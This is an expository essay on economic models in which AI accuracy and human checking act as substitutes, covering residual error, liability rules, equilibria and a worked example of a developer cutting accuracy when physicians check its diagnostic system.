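# Human checking and machine accuracy as substitutes in delegated decisions

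## The machine, the person who checks it and the developer who builds it

Many organisations let a machine propose a decision and have a person check the proposal before anyone acts on it. Lawyers check filings drafted by a language model, annotators correct labels assigned by software, and physicians review suggested diagnoses. The machine's accuracy and the checker's care are both safeguards, and an error does harm only if both fail. The stronger one safeguard is, the less the other adds, so whoever provides one may put less into it when the other looks strong. Economists and computer scientists have modelled when this happens, how much harm it does, and which laws and pay schemes change it.

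Suppose a diagnostic system processes a patient's record and recommends an operation. The physician can take the time to verify the recommendation before deciding whether to operate, or can simply follow it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) builds its model of legal responsibility around cases like this one. In its example of a fault, the system bases a diagnosis on a fabricated research study. A physician who notices the fabrication ignores the advice, but one who does not may harm the patient. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of responding US physicians used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

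### Three choices

The developer, the company that builds the system, moves first. It starts from the accuracy that existing technology gives everyone for free, decides how much to spend on raising it, for instance with better data or more testing, and sets a price. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, the physician sees the price and knows the general state of the technology, but does not see what this developer spent. The physician therefore has to decide whether to buy based on the accuracy they expect.

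The physician is the operator, who uses the system's output and makes the decision. After seeing the recommendation, the operator chooses whether to check it and how thoroughly. The effort this takes is easy to underestimate. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides checking into three steps. The physician must confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the system attributes to them, that the system interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits the patient. Looking up a citation is quick, but the rest can require reconstructing the whole argument, in which case using the system saves the physician no work.

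Finally, the physician makes the decision. A physician who has found a fault discards the recommendation and relies on what they knew before. One who has checked and found nothing still can't be sure the output is sound, because the check may have missed a fault.

### How often an error gets through

Four quantities describe the outcome. Machine accuracy, written a, is the probability that the output is sound. The catch rate, m, is the probability that a person who checks a faulty output finds the fault. Checking effort, e, is the amount of costly attention that the person chooses to spend. Residual error is the share of decisions in which the machine errs and the checker misses it:

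residual error = (1 − a) × (1 − m)

Suppose the system is 90% accurate and the physician, who checks every case, catches 80% of faults. Of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are faulty. The physician catches 80 of those and misses 20, so 2% of decisions go wrong, compared with 10% without checking. The physician lets 920 recommendations stand, of which 900 are sound, so a recommendation that passes the check has about a 98% chance of being sound.

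The catch rate depends on effort, so it is often clearer to write m(e). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), a study of how to pay people who check AI output, uses the same product but includes effort explicitly. In its setting, a person who makes no effort submits the machine's answer, and with each further unit of effort the person catches fewer additional faults than with the one before.

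The formula can be applied to real counts, with some care. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians hold voice consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these consultations, the physicians saw live suggestions from a diagnostic assistant. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140, and in 29 of those 51 the physician's first diagnosis agreed with it. Accuracy was about 64%, the catch rate was at most 43%, and residual error was 29 in 140, or 20.7%. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases and the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The assistant also did not cause all 29 errors, since some cases mislead both people and machines. In a comparison group, physicians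 who could not see the suggestions made the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 19 of 47 cases.

That last point is a problem for the formula, which multiplies two averages as if every fault were equally easy to find. A study of pathologists, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, collected 920 AI-assisted reviews of tissue slides. In 19 of them the model and the pathologist both got the diagnosis wrong, and all 19 came from six cases that had features such as artefacts or awkward cuts through the tissue. Suppose half of the system's faults are obvious and the physician catches all of them, while the other half are subtle and the physician catches 60%. The average catch rate is 80%, as before. If the developer then eliminates the obvious faults, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, and the formula with m held at 80% predicts that residual error falls from 2%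 to 1%. It stays at 2%, because the physician was already catching every fault the developer removed.

The formula also assumes that the checker never rejects a sound output, an assumption De Chiara and colleagues make explicitly in their model. Clinicians do sometimes reject sound outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of the diagnosis of a disorder of the oesophagus, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected 104 of the 499 AI recommendations that differed from their own first diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104 cases. Because sound outputs far outnumber faulty ones, even a low rate of wrongful rejection matters. If the physician in the example rejected 5% of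 the sound recommendations and decided wrongly each time, those rejections alone would make 4.5% of all decisions wrong, more than twice the residual error.

Finally, a person who catches a fault may still make the wrong decision. In the model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker who detects an error redoes the task alone and may fail at it. If the physician working unaided is right 75% of the time, the value in the paper's illustration, then 20 of the 80 caught faults still end in a wrong decision, and the total share of wrong decisions is 4% instead of 2%. De Chiara and colleagues define accuracy (a) as the chance that the system's information is exact, but they assume that an inexact signal is still right half the time by luck, so a system with a = 90% gives the correct signal in 95% of cases.

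The simple product is still the right place to start, because the argument about incentives depends only on harm requiring two failures. It is less reliable for predicting how much harm remains.

### Who pays for a missed fault

Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. The patient is a third party who neither built the system nor chose to rely on it. If a decision that followed the machine harms the patient, the physician must compensate the patient under operator liability, and the developer must do so under developer liability. The rule affects both how much the developer spends on accuracy and how carefully the physician checks.

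American law has not settled whether the physician or the developer is liable for an AI's mistakes. The Federation of State Medical Boards wrote in a 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities ended without liability for the developer, whose licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the American Medical Association asked instead for laws that protect physicians who used an AI product as intended and require AI companies to carry adequate insurance. In the association's survey, 31% of respondents ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI.

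Checking can carry a legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers found physicians who depart from an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A physician may therefore hesitate to override the AI even after finding a fault in its advice.

Apart from any compensation owed, a failed operation damages the physician's reputation, and most physicians mind harming a patient whoever pays. De Chiara and colleagues combine both effects in a single term for reputation, so the physician in their model has some reason to check under any liability rule.

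### Best replies and equilibrium

A party's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what the other party does. In an invented example, each missed fault costs the physician $1,000 in lost reputation and the developer $1,000 in compensation. A check costs the physician $50 and catches 80% of faults. At 90% accuracy, one output in ten is faulty, so a check saves the physician 0.10 × 0.80 × $1,000 = $80 on average, and the best reply is to check. At 95% accuracy, a check saves only $40, so the best reply is to skip it.

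This is a rational choice, not a result of laziness or misplaced trust. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) makes the same point about a person who either accepts the machine's answer or works out the case alone. That person may rationally accept the answer even when working alone would be more accurate, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

The developer's best reply likewise depends on whether physicians check. Suppose raising accuracy from 90% to 95% costs the developer $30 per decision. If no physician checks, the improvement prevents five missed faults in every hundred decisions and saves $50 per decision, so the developer makes it. If physicians check, they would have caught four of those five faults anyway, so the improvement saves only $10 per decision and the developer doesn't make it.

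In an equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing its choice alone. These figures produce two equilibria. In one, the system is 90% accurate, the physician checks, and residual error is 2%. In the other, the system is 95% accurate, nobody checks, and residual error is 5%. Patients fare worse with the more accurate system because nobody checks it. Other figures would give different outcomes, possibly a single equilibrium, but the example shows that accuracy alone does not determine how many errors reach the patient.

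Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what each party expects, because neither can see what the other does. The system's accuracy is private information, known to the developer but not to the physician, who can only infer it by working out how much a developer in that position would find worth spending. In equilibrium this inference is correct on average. But a developer that quietly improves its system cannot charge more for it, because the buyer sees no difference at the time of purchase. The physician's effort is also hidden. A hospital sees the signature under a diagnosis but can rarely tell whether the physician spent ten minutes reading or ten seconds.

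### Being able to check and choosing to check

"Better checking" can mean that people have become more capable of finding faults or that they have decided to look harder. The models keep these apart. De Chiara and colleagues treat the catch rate as a fixed ability and let the physician decide only whether to use it, at a given cost. Huang and colleagues let effort vary and give each worker a separate ability, α, which they call verification reliability. One of their formulas for the catch rate is

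m(e) = 1 − exp(−αe)

where exp is the exponential function and e runs from 0 to 1. A physician with an ability of 2 who spends half of the maximum effort catches 63% of faults. Doubling the effort raises this to 86%, and so does doubling the ability at the old effort. Anyone who sees only the catch rate cannot tell the two apart.

Training and better tools raise ability, while pay, liability and spare time change how much effort a physician chooses to put in. Greater ability can also lead a physician to put in less effort or more. The physician whose ability has doubled could halve the effort and still catch 63% of faults, so the training would save time but prevent no additional errors. For a physician who was not checking at all, the same training may make checking worthwhile. With the dollar figures above and a 94% accurate system, a $50 check saves only $48 on average if it finds 80%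 of faults, but $54 if it finds 90%.

The developer cares about the catch rate it expects from its customers, whatever mix of skill and effort produces it. This raises two questions. How much less does the developer invest in accuracy when people become better at checking? And how much less do people check when the machine becomes more accurate, and can the loss of checking outweigh the gain in accuracy?

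## What it means for checking and accuracy to be substitutes

Both questions assume that checking and accuracy are substitutes, which can mean two things. The first is that the better the checking, the less harm a further gain in accuracy prevents. This is a claim about technology, and it follows directly from the formula for residual error. The second is a claim about behaviour, that when one party does more, the other chooses to do less. Whether that happens depends on who bears the loss as well as on the formula. Neither claim implies that anyone is choosing badly.

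### What a gain in accuracy is worth

Let H be the harm, in money, from a faulty output that gets past the checker. The expected loss per decision is

L = (1 − a)(1 − m)H

Each unit of accuracy then reduces expected harm by (1 − m)H, because a fault that the developer removes would have done harm only if the checker had missed it. With H = 100, an extra percentage point of accuracy reduces expected harm per decision by 1 when nobody checks, 0.6 when the checker catches 40% of faults, and 0.2 when the checker catches 80%.

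Two inputs are technical substitutes when more of one lowers the benefit of a further unit of the other. The test is the sign of the cross-effect, which here is

∂²L/∂a∂m = H

A positive cross-partial derivative of the loss means that each input reduces the loss by less when there is more of the other. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the relation is always mutual. Raising the catch rate reduces the loss by (1 − a)H per unit, and this reduction shrinks as accuracy rises. Likewise, raising accuracy reduces the loss by less when the catch rate is higher.

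Halving the machine's error rate halves residual error at any catch rate. But the developer pays for the improvement in money, so its value depends on the absolute reduction in residual error, which shrinks as checking improves.

Two inputs can be substitutes in this sense even if they provide different kinds of information. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a decision that fits the following medical case. Software predicts whether a patient is ill, and the physician investigates a separate matter, whether treatment would help this patient if the illness were present. The two economists call these inputs complementary because they cover separate dimensions. In their model the physician treats only after a positive prediction, and holds back on learning that treatment would do no good. Let v be the probability that treatment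 would help a patient who had the illness, and measure effort e by the probability that the physician finds out. The expected loss after a positive prediction is then

(1 − a)(1 − (1 − v)e)c

where c is the harm from treating a healthy patient. This is the same product as before, with a catch rate of (1 − v)e. If v is 50% and the physician finds out 80% of the time, the catch rate is 40%. The physician never discovers that the prediction was false, but by holding back prevents the harm all the same. More investigation therefore lowers the value of accuracy, although it doesn't lower it to zero. After a negative prediction the physician doesn't investigate at all, so only better software can prevent a missed illness.

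### From the technology to the parties' choices

The behavioural claim comes from the economics of competing firms. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a discussion paper with a 1985 journal version, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) asked how rivals respond when a firm competes more aggressively, by cutting its price or raising its output. The firms' products are strategic substitutes if the firm's aggression lowers the extra profit that rivals would gain from being more aggressive themselves, and strategic complements if it raises that extra profit. Knowing whether firms choose prices or quantities is not enough to tell which case applies, so one has to work out what each party gains. For example, price competition with linear demand produces strategic complements, but so does quantity competition when demand has constant elasticity.

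The same is true of a developer and an operator. Suppose the developer bears a share s of the expected loss, through compensation or through lower prices and lost sales. A unit of accuracy is then worth s(1 − m)H to the developer. If s is positive, better checking reduces this value, and the developer's best reply is to invest less. If s is zero, accuracy is worth nothing to the developer at any catch rate, so better checking can't reduce the developer's incentive to invest.

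For example, suppose H is 100 and existing technology provides 60% accuracy for free. The developer pays no compensation, and because accuracy is private it cannot charge more for a better system, so it would lose any money it spent on accuracy. It therefore leaves accuracy at 60% whether physicians catch no faults or 80% of them, even though the value of a percentage point of accuracy to the two parties together falls from 1 to 0.2. Checking and accuracy are technical substitutes here, but the developer does not treat them as strategic substitutes.

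A physician who bears the loss checks less as the system becomes more accurate, because a check that is worth its cost with one system may not be with a more accurate one, as in the earlier example of the $50 check. Strategic substitution can therefore run in only one direction, unlike technical substitution. Obidzinski and Oytana also find that the user's response depends on liability. In their model, a user who bears some of the liability makes less effort as accuracy rises, while a user who bears none makes no effort at any level of accuracy.

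How often either extreme occurs is an empirical question. Most physicians have some stake through their reputation, as De Chiara and colleagues assume. A developer whose licence leaves all responsibility with doctors could have almost no stake, unless it loses customers over faults.

It also matters whether the second party can see what the first has done. Shavell (1982), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, studied accidents in which the first party anticipates how the second will respond. A developer whose users can observe accuracy is in the first party's position. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a manufacturer that pays part of the damages has a reason to hold accuracy down, because users of a more accurate system would make less effort and prevent fewer of the remaining errors. If users cannot observe accuracy, the developer cannot influence their effort this way,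 because a change they cannot see does not affect how much effort they make.

### Why more residual error can be efficient

Technical substitution has consequences even when there is only one party. Imagine a hospital that builds its own diagnostic system, bears all the harm from errors, and gets checking for free at a fixed catch rate. Harm is again 100 per missed fault and baseline accuracy is 60%. Raising accuracy by x costs 150x² per decision, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. The hospital chooses x to minimise the sum of expected harm and development cost:

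(0.4 − x)(1 − m) × 100 + 150x²

It keeps improving the system until the next unit of accuracy costs as much as it saves. That happens when 300x = 100(1 − m), so x = (1 − m)/3. The table gives the results for three catch rates. Costs are per decision, and all figures are rounded.

| Catch rate | Accuracy | Residual error | Development cost | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 6.7% | 16.7 | 6.7 | 23.3 |
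| 0.4 | 0.80 | 12% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 6.7% | 0.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

Accuracy falls steadily as checking improves, but residual error first rises and then returns to where it began. Putting the hospital's choice of x into the formula for residual error gives

residual error = (1 − m)(0.4 − (1 − m)/3)

which reaches its maximum of 12% at m = 0.4. Only a catch rate above 0.8 brings residual error below the level the hospital had with no checking at all.

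The rise and fall come from two opposing effects. Raising the catch rate m by one percentage point stops some of the machine's existing faults, but it also leads the hospital to lower accuracy by a third of a point, and the checker misses some of the new faults. Near m = 0, the machine errs in only 6.7% of cases, so the extra checking stops faults in about 0.07% of decisions, while nearly all the new faults get through, affecting about 0.33% of decisions. At m = 0.4, the machine errs in 20% of cases and the checker misses 60% of faults, so the two effects cancel, at 0.2% of decisions each. At m = 0.8, the extra checking stops faults in 0.33% of decisions, and new faults get through in only 0.07%.

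This pattern depends on accuracy being fairly cheap. If improvements cost 250x² instead, the hospital without checking stops at 80% accuracy, which leaves more faults for a checker to catch. Residual error then falls as the catch rate rises, from 20% to 16.8% to 7.2% at the same three rates. Technical substitution therefore guarantees that this hospital will lower accuracy when checking improves, but it does not guarantee that more errors will get through.

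Total cost falls in every case, because the hospital could always leave accuracy unchanged and let fewer errors through. With a catch rate of 0.4 and accuracy kept at 93%, residual error would be 4% and total cost 20.7. Letting accuracy fall to 80% saves 10.7 in development and adds 8 in expected harm, so total cost falls to 18. Even if checking at that catch rate were not free, the hospital would gain by paying up to 5.3 per decision for it, although it would end up with almost twice as many wrong decisions as it would without checking.

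Accident economics uses the same standard. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) takes the social goal to be minimizing the sum of accident losses and the costs of care. In one of his examples, an accident would do 100 of damage. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability of an accident from 15% to 10%, and high care costs another 3 and cuts it to 8%. High care would prevent more accidents, but moderate care is optimal because the extra 3 spent on high care reduces expected losses by only 2. In *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, Cirace (1992) gives the example of American road deaths, which numbered about 47,000 in 1986. Eliminating them would require very low speed limits and larger, heavier cars, and Cirace doubts that many people would accept these changes.

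Applying this standard to medicine is open to the objection that it can leave patients worse off. The hospital in the example both saves the money and bears the harm. If a developer saves the money and patients suffer the additional errors, total cost may still fall, but the patients lose unless someone compensates them. Shavell leaves distribution out of the analysis on the ground that taxes and transfers can correct it, and concedes that anyone who doubts this might choose legal rules differently. H must also include everything the patient loses. If it is too low, the accuracy that looks efficient will also be too low.

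Still, strategic substitution is not evidence of a failure, and neither is a fall in accuracy or a rise in residual error after checking improves. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, users make less effort when accuracy is higher. Both accuracy and effort are still socially optimal if users judge accuracy correctly and bear the whole loss, because the price they are willing to pay then gives the manufacturer the right incentive.

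The outcome is inefficient only if something else goes wrong, such as one party ignoring losses that fall on another. This happens in the earlier example with two equilibria, where each missed fault costs the physician and the developer $1,000 each. When the system is 95% accurate and nobody checks, the two parties together lose $130 per decision, of which $30 pays for accuracy and $100 is the expected cost of missed faults. When the system is 90% accurate and the physician checks, they lose $90. With the more accurate system, the physician skips the $50 check because it would save them only $40. It would save the developer another $40, so a single party bearing both losses would check. A developer that ignores part of the harm can underinvest in accuracy for the same reason.

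### The same distinction in accident law

In accident law, Dari Mattiacci and Parisi (*The Economics of Tort Law*) distinguish bilateral precaution, where both parties must act to prevent an accident, from alternative precaution, where either can prevent it alone. When either party's precaution is enough, it is wasteful for both to take precautions.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, define a similar pair of categories by the cross-effect. Care is "joint" when more spending by one party makes the other's spending more productive, and "alternative" when it makes the other's spending less productive. Accuracy and checking are alternative care by this definition. In the extreme case of perfect substitutes, for which they cite Shavell and Landes and Posner's *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*, the best level of care for one party is zero if the other takes care.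 Only the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent the accident more cheaply, should then act. If an injurer can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10 and the victim can prevent it by spending 20, only the injurer should take the precaution.

The same two parties may face both kinds of care, as in *LeRoy Fibre Co. v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway*, a 1914 US Supreme Court case in which sparks from a locomotive had burned flax that a manufacturer kept beside the track. Cirace analyses the case with invented figures adapted from Richard Posner, a judge and legal economist. The fire does $1,000 of damage. The railway could prevent it alone by fitting a powerful spark arrester for $110, or the manufacturer could prevent it alone by moving the flax 200 feet away for $100. The cheapest solution is for the railway to fit an ordinary arrester for $25 and the manufacturer to move the flax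 100 feet for $50.

The powerful arrester makes moving the flax pointless, so those two precautions are perfect substitutes. The ordinary arrester is useless unless the manufacturer also moves the flax, so it and the shorter move are complements. Whether two precautions are substitutes therefore depends on what they are, as well as on who takes them.

Checking and accuracy lie between these cases. Each is useful on its own, and each remains useful alongside the other unless the other is perfect. The hospital with an 80% catch rate still raised accuracy from 60% to 67%. A rule that told only the party with lower costs to act would lose that improvement, and Shavell warns that this "least-cost avoider" model is misleading for accidents in which both sides should take precautions.

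Shavell's own two-party example, unlike the product formula, makes the two precautions mild complements. It concerns injurers and victims, such as drivers and cyclists. The probability of an accident is 15% if neither takes care, 12% if only the victim does, 10% if only the injurer does, and 6% if both do. The injurer's care therefore lowers the probability by 5 points when the victim is careless and by 6 when the victim is careful. Under the product formula, where each party's care removes a fixed proportion of the risk, the probability with both taking care would be 8%, and the injurer's care would lower it by only 4 points when the victim is careful. If the probability with both taking care were 7%, the two precautions would be independent. Precautions are complements when together they reduce the risk by more than the sum of what each achieves alone, and some kinds of checking may meet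 that condition.

In this example too, making one party's care more effective may not give that party a reason to take it. Without liability, Shavell's injurers take no care however careful the victims are, even though the victims' care would make theirs more effective. Victims take care because they bear the whole loss. The probability of an accident is then 12%, and the total cost is 14, compared with 11 if both took care.

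When either party's care can prevent the harm, both are more likely to take too little, because each is tempted to leave the work to the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa argue that this temptation is strongest for perfect substitutes. They study parties who do not know each other's costs, and so cannot tell which of them a court will later treat as the least-cost avoider. A party who takes care bears the whole cost but lowers the expected liability of both, so both take too little care.

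## How better checking lowers a developer's investment in accuracy

Users who are good at checking can lead a developer to spend less on accuracy. How much less depends on what an uncaught error costs the developer and on whether users actually check, which depends on how accurate they believe the machine is. De Chiara and colleagues model these decisions together. Only their version with developer liability is relevant here, because a developer that owes no compensation keeps its investment at the baseline whatever the catch rate.

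### A risky operation and an imperfect adviser

A physician chooses between a safe treatment and a risky operation. The safe treatment has a payoff of zero and harms nobody. The operation brings the physician a gain of V, but with probability q the patient has a condition, which nobody can observe beforehand, that makes the operation go wrong. The patient then suffers harm H, which is larger than V, and the physician loses d in reputation. The analysis focuses on operations for which q(H + d) is larger than V, so that operating without further information would do more harm than good.

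The AI system recommends for or against operating. Its information is sound with probability a. Otherwise, it chooses between the two recommendations at random with equal probability, so its recommendation is correct with probability (1 + a)/2.

If the system advises against operating, the physician chooses the safe treatment. If it advises in favour, the physician can operate at once, check first, or choose the safe treatment anyway. A check costs k and exposes a faulty recommendation with probability m. A physician who finds a fault learns that the advice is worthless, but not that the operation would fail, so the risk of failure returns to q, its value before the system gave any advice.

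By then the developer has chosen how far to raise accuracy above the free baseline and has set a price. The physician sees only the price. As the only seller, the developer can charge everything the physician expects to gain from the system, so its profit equals their joint profit. Because the developer also compensates injured patients in full, joint profit measures the welfare of all three parties.

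### When the physician checks

Under developer liability the physician risks only d, so operating without any information would bring them V − qd on average. Suppose this is negative. Each fault the physician finds then saves them qd − V, because they give up an operation with a negative expected payoff. If qd were smaller than V, the physician would operate whatever the check revealed, and so would never check.

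The system produces a faulty recommendation to operate with probability (1 − a)/2, and the check catches a share m of these. The physician pays k every time the system recommends operating, which happens with probability [1 + (1 − 2q)a]/2. Checking is therefore at least as good as operating at once when

m(1 − a)(qd − V) ≥ k[1 + (1 − 2q)a]

The left side shrinks as accuracy rises, because there are fewer faults to find. Solving for a gives the highest accuracy at which the physician still checks:

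upper limit = [m(qd − V) − k] / [m(qd − V) + (1 − 2q)k]

There is also a lower limit. If the system is poor enough, even a recommendation that has passed a check isn't worth acting on, and the physician chooses the safe treatment without spending k. Comparing checking with the safe treatment gives

lower limit = [(1 − m)(qd − V) + k] / [(1 − m)(qd − V) + 2(1 − q)V − (1 − 2q)k]

The physician checks only between these limits. The range exists only if the catch rate is high enough relative to the cost of checking, which requires m/k to be at least qd/[V(qd − V)]. A higher catch rate or a lower checking cost widens the range at both ends.

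### The developer's two investment rules

A patient comes to harm only if the machine's information is unsound, the coin toss comes out in favour of operating, the patient has the bad condition, and the physician fails to catch the fault. With checking, the probability of all four is

chance of harm = q(1 − a)(1 − m)/2

This is the product formula for residual error multiplied by q/2, because only some missed faults lead to harm. Without checking, the factor (1 − m) drops out.

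The developer pays H each time harm occurs. It raises accuracy until the cost of a further unit equals the compensation that the unit saves:

- marginal cost = qH/2 if the physician does not check
- marginal cost = (1 − m)qH/2 if the physician checks

Under developer liability, only three levels of accuracy are possible in equilibrium (De Chiara and colleagues, Lemma 1). The developer stays at the baseline if it expects no sale. Otherwise it chooses the level given by one of the two rules, and the level without checking is always higher.

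Better checking can lower accuracy in two ways. If the physician already checks, each increase in the catch rate m reduces the compensation at stake, and accuracy declines gradually. If the physician does not check, their skill has no effect on the developer until m rises enough that they start checking. The developer's incentive then falls from qH/2 to (1 − m)qH/2, a four-fifths reduction when m is 80%, and accuracy drops all at once.

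Economists had already studied this kind of substitution in ordinary products. In *Ex ante Investment, Ex post Remedy, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2010) model a firm that can invest in quality before a sale and recall defective goods afterwards. Heavier liability makes the firm more willing to recall, and because recalls prevent some of the harm, the firm may invest less in quality at the start. This substitution effect competes with an output effect, in which consumers buy more of a product when its maker is liable, so investment in quality pays off over more units. In the model of the physician's AI system, the user provides the later remedy instead of the developer. That model also has no output effect, because it has a single buyer of a single system.

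### A worked example

In De Chiara and colleagues' numerical illustration, the physician has a small reputational stake and never checks under developer liability, so the illustration cannot show how better checking affects accuracy. The following example uses invented numbers to show that effect. The gain from operating is V = 4, the harm to the patient is H = 5, and the loss of reputation is d = 14. The bad condition has probability q = 0.3, a check costs k = 0.1, and baseline accuracy is 25%. Raising accuracy by x costs 2.5(1.25x)²/2, which has the same form as the cost curve in their illustration.

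Without a machine, this physician would not operate, because the expected loss of reputation, 0.3 × 14 = 4.2, exceeds the gain of 4. Finding a fault is therefore worth only 0.2 to them. A check costs half that, so it is worthwhile only if it is reliable.

At a catch rate of 50%, the physician won't check at any level of accuracy, because the ratio m/k is 5 and checking would require 5.25. The developer expects this and follows the first rule. The developer's marginal cost is 3.906x, and setting this equal to qH/2 = 0.75 gives x = 0.192, so accuracy is 44.2%.

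Suppose training raises the catch rate to 80%. The physician is then willing to check any system with accuracy between 2.5% and 30%. If the developer expects checking, it sets 3.906x equal to 0.15, which gives x = 0.038 and an accuracy of 28.8%. This is within the range, so the physician does check. The table compares the two outcomes, with money amounts per decision.

| Catch rate | Physician checks | Accuracy | Price | Development cost | Expected compensation | Joint profit | Chance of harm |
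|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 44.2% | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 8.4% |
| 80% | Yes | 28.8% | 0.74 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 2.1% |

Patients are much safer after the training, but joint profit is lower. Before the training, the physician operates on 588 of every 1,000 patients; 505 of these operations succeed and 84 do harm (figures are rounded). Afterwards, the physician operates on only 273, with 252 successes and 21 cases of harm. The number of harmed patients falls by 62, but 253 patients miss an operation that would have helped, many of them because the physician found a fault in advice that happened to be right. The lost successes reduce joint profit slightly more than the avoided harm raises it, and the physician's time reduces it further. The developer's savings do not make up the difference.

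Joint profit falls because accuracy falls. Had accuracy stayed at 44.2%, better checking by the physician, with a catch rate of 80%, would have raised joint profit from 0.69 to 1.01. The fall in accuracy lowers joint profit by 0.38, which is more than that gain.

Nearly all of this fall in accuracy happens when checking begins. In the example, checking can be part of an equilibrium only once the catch rate reaches about 78.7%, where accuracy would drop from 44.2% to 29.1%. Raising the catch rate to 80% lowers accuracy by another quarter of a percentage point. Accuracy then declines slowly, to 26.9% at a catch rate of 90% and close to the baseline of 25% when checking is nearly perfect. Over this range, joint profit rises slightly, from 0.63 to just under 0.65, and the chance of harm keeps falling. In this example, the gradual decline in accuracy lowers joint profit by less than the better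 checking raises it, so an improvement in checking can be harmful only because of the initial drop.

### Why the developer ignores the physician's gain

De Chiara and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that a higher catch rate may *inefficiently* reduce accuracy. A single owner of both the machine and the checking, like the hospital in the earlier example, would also cut back on accuracy, so "inefficiently" refers to cuts that go further than such an owner would choose.

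They can go further because accuracy benefits the physician as well as the developer. A sound system recommends more of the operations that will succeed and spares the physician failures that would damage their reputation. In the example, when nobody checks, an extra ten percentage points of accuracy are worth 0.365 per decision to the two together. The developer gains only 0.075 of this, in saved compensation, and the physician gains the rest. The developer ignores the physician's share because it cannot charge for accuracy that the physician does not see.

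Checking widens the gap between what accuracy is worth to the two parties together and what it is worth to the developer. With a catch rate of 80%, ten extra points of accuracy are worth 0.295 to the two parties together, about a fifth less than without checking, but only 0.015 to the developer, four fifths less. Checking prevents harm from faulty advice, but a physician who discards that advice is left with the safe treatment and a payoff of zero. A more accurate system would have given them advice they could use. The developer pays only for harm, so its only reason to improve accuracy is to prevent harm, most of which checking already prevents.

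The developer itself loses from this. The physician foresees that accuracy will be low and pays 0.74 instead of 1.18, and the developer bears the whole loss because it collects the whole joint profit. It would promise 44.2% accuracy if the promise were credible. A party that bore every consequence would go much further, raising accuracy to 100% under this cost curve and earning 1.70. (De Chiara and colleagues rule out that extreme in their general model by making perfect accuracy infinitely expensive.) The developer in the example therefore underinvests whether or not anyone checks.

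Under Proposition 3, a physician with more reputation to lose may also refuse to follow a system below some minimum accuracy. If the developer's own incentives don't lead it to reach that minimum, it leaves accuracy at the baseline. Under the same proposition, a better baseline can reduce joint profit by raising accuracy just above the level at which the physician would have checked.

### Which outcome occurs at a catch rate of 80%

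The comparison in the table depends on the physician starting to check once their catch rate reaches 80%, which is doubtful. As in the earlier example of the $50 check, there are two equilibria, and either expectation about accuracy is self-fulfilling.

If the physician expects 28.8%, they check, and the developer's best reply to checking is 28.8%. If they expect 44.2%, this is above the 30% limit, so they don't check, and the developer's best reply to that is 44.2%. Neither party gains by departing from either outcome alone. A developer that faces no checking and secretly cuts accuracy to 28.8% saves 0.07 in development but expects to pay 0.12 more in compensation. A developer that faces checking and secretly raises accuracy to 44.2% spends 0.07 more and saves only 0.02. (There is a third equilibrium, in which accuracy is exactly 30% and the physician checks about 92% of the time, but it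 is unstable: a little more checking than that would lead the developer to cut accuracy, and the physician would then always check.)

De Chiara and colleagues determine which outcome occurs by having the developer compare the two. Under their condition (5), the developer prefers the higher accuracy only if the savings in compensation cover the extra development cost. In the example, compensation and development together cost 0.49 without checking and 0.11 with it, so the developer prefers to have its system checked, and accuracy is 28.8%.

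This comparison has two problems. First, being checked is cheaper for the developer at any catch rate above zero, because it could keep the higher accuracy and still pay less compensation when customers catch some of the faults. Condition (5) therefore never holds. Second, the comparison puts the drop in accuracy at the wrong point. De Chiara and colleagues write that a rise in m makes the condition harder to satisfy, which suggests that accuracy drops when the condition first fails. Under their rule, the drop comes earlier or later than any such comparison would imply, at the point where the lower accuracy enters the range in which the physician checks (78.7% in the worked example).

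The more serious problem is that the condition leaves out the price. The paper argues that the price does not affect the developer's preference, which would be correct if it were the same in both outcomes. By the paper's own formulas, it is 1.18 when the physician trusts the system and 0.74 when the physician checks it. If the price and the physician's plans are already settled when the developer chooses accuracy, the developer can ignore the price, but it also cannot bring about checking, because the physician will not notice its choice. If the developer can instead steer the physician towards one outcome, the price changes with the outcome and has to be counted. Counting it reverses the result, because checking saves the developer 0.38 in costs but loses it 0.44 in revenue. The developer would therefore prefer a trusting physician and the more accurate system.

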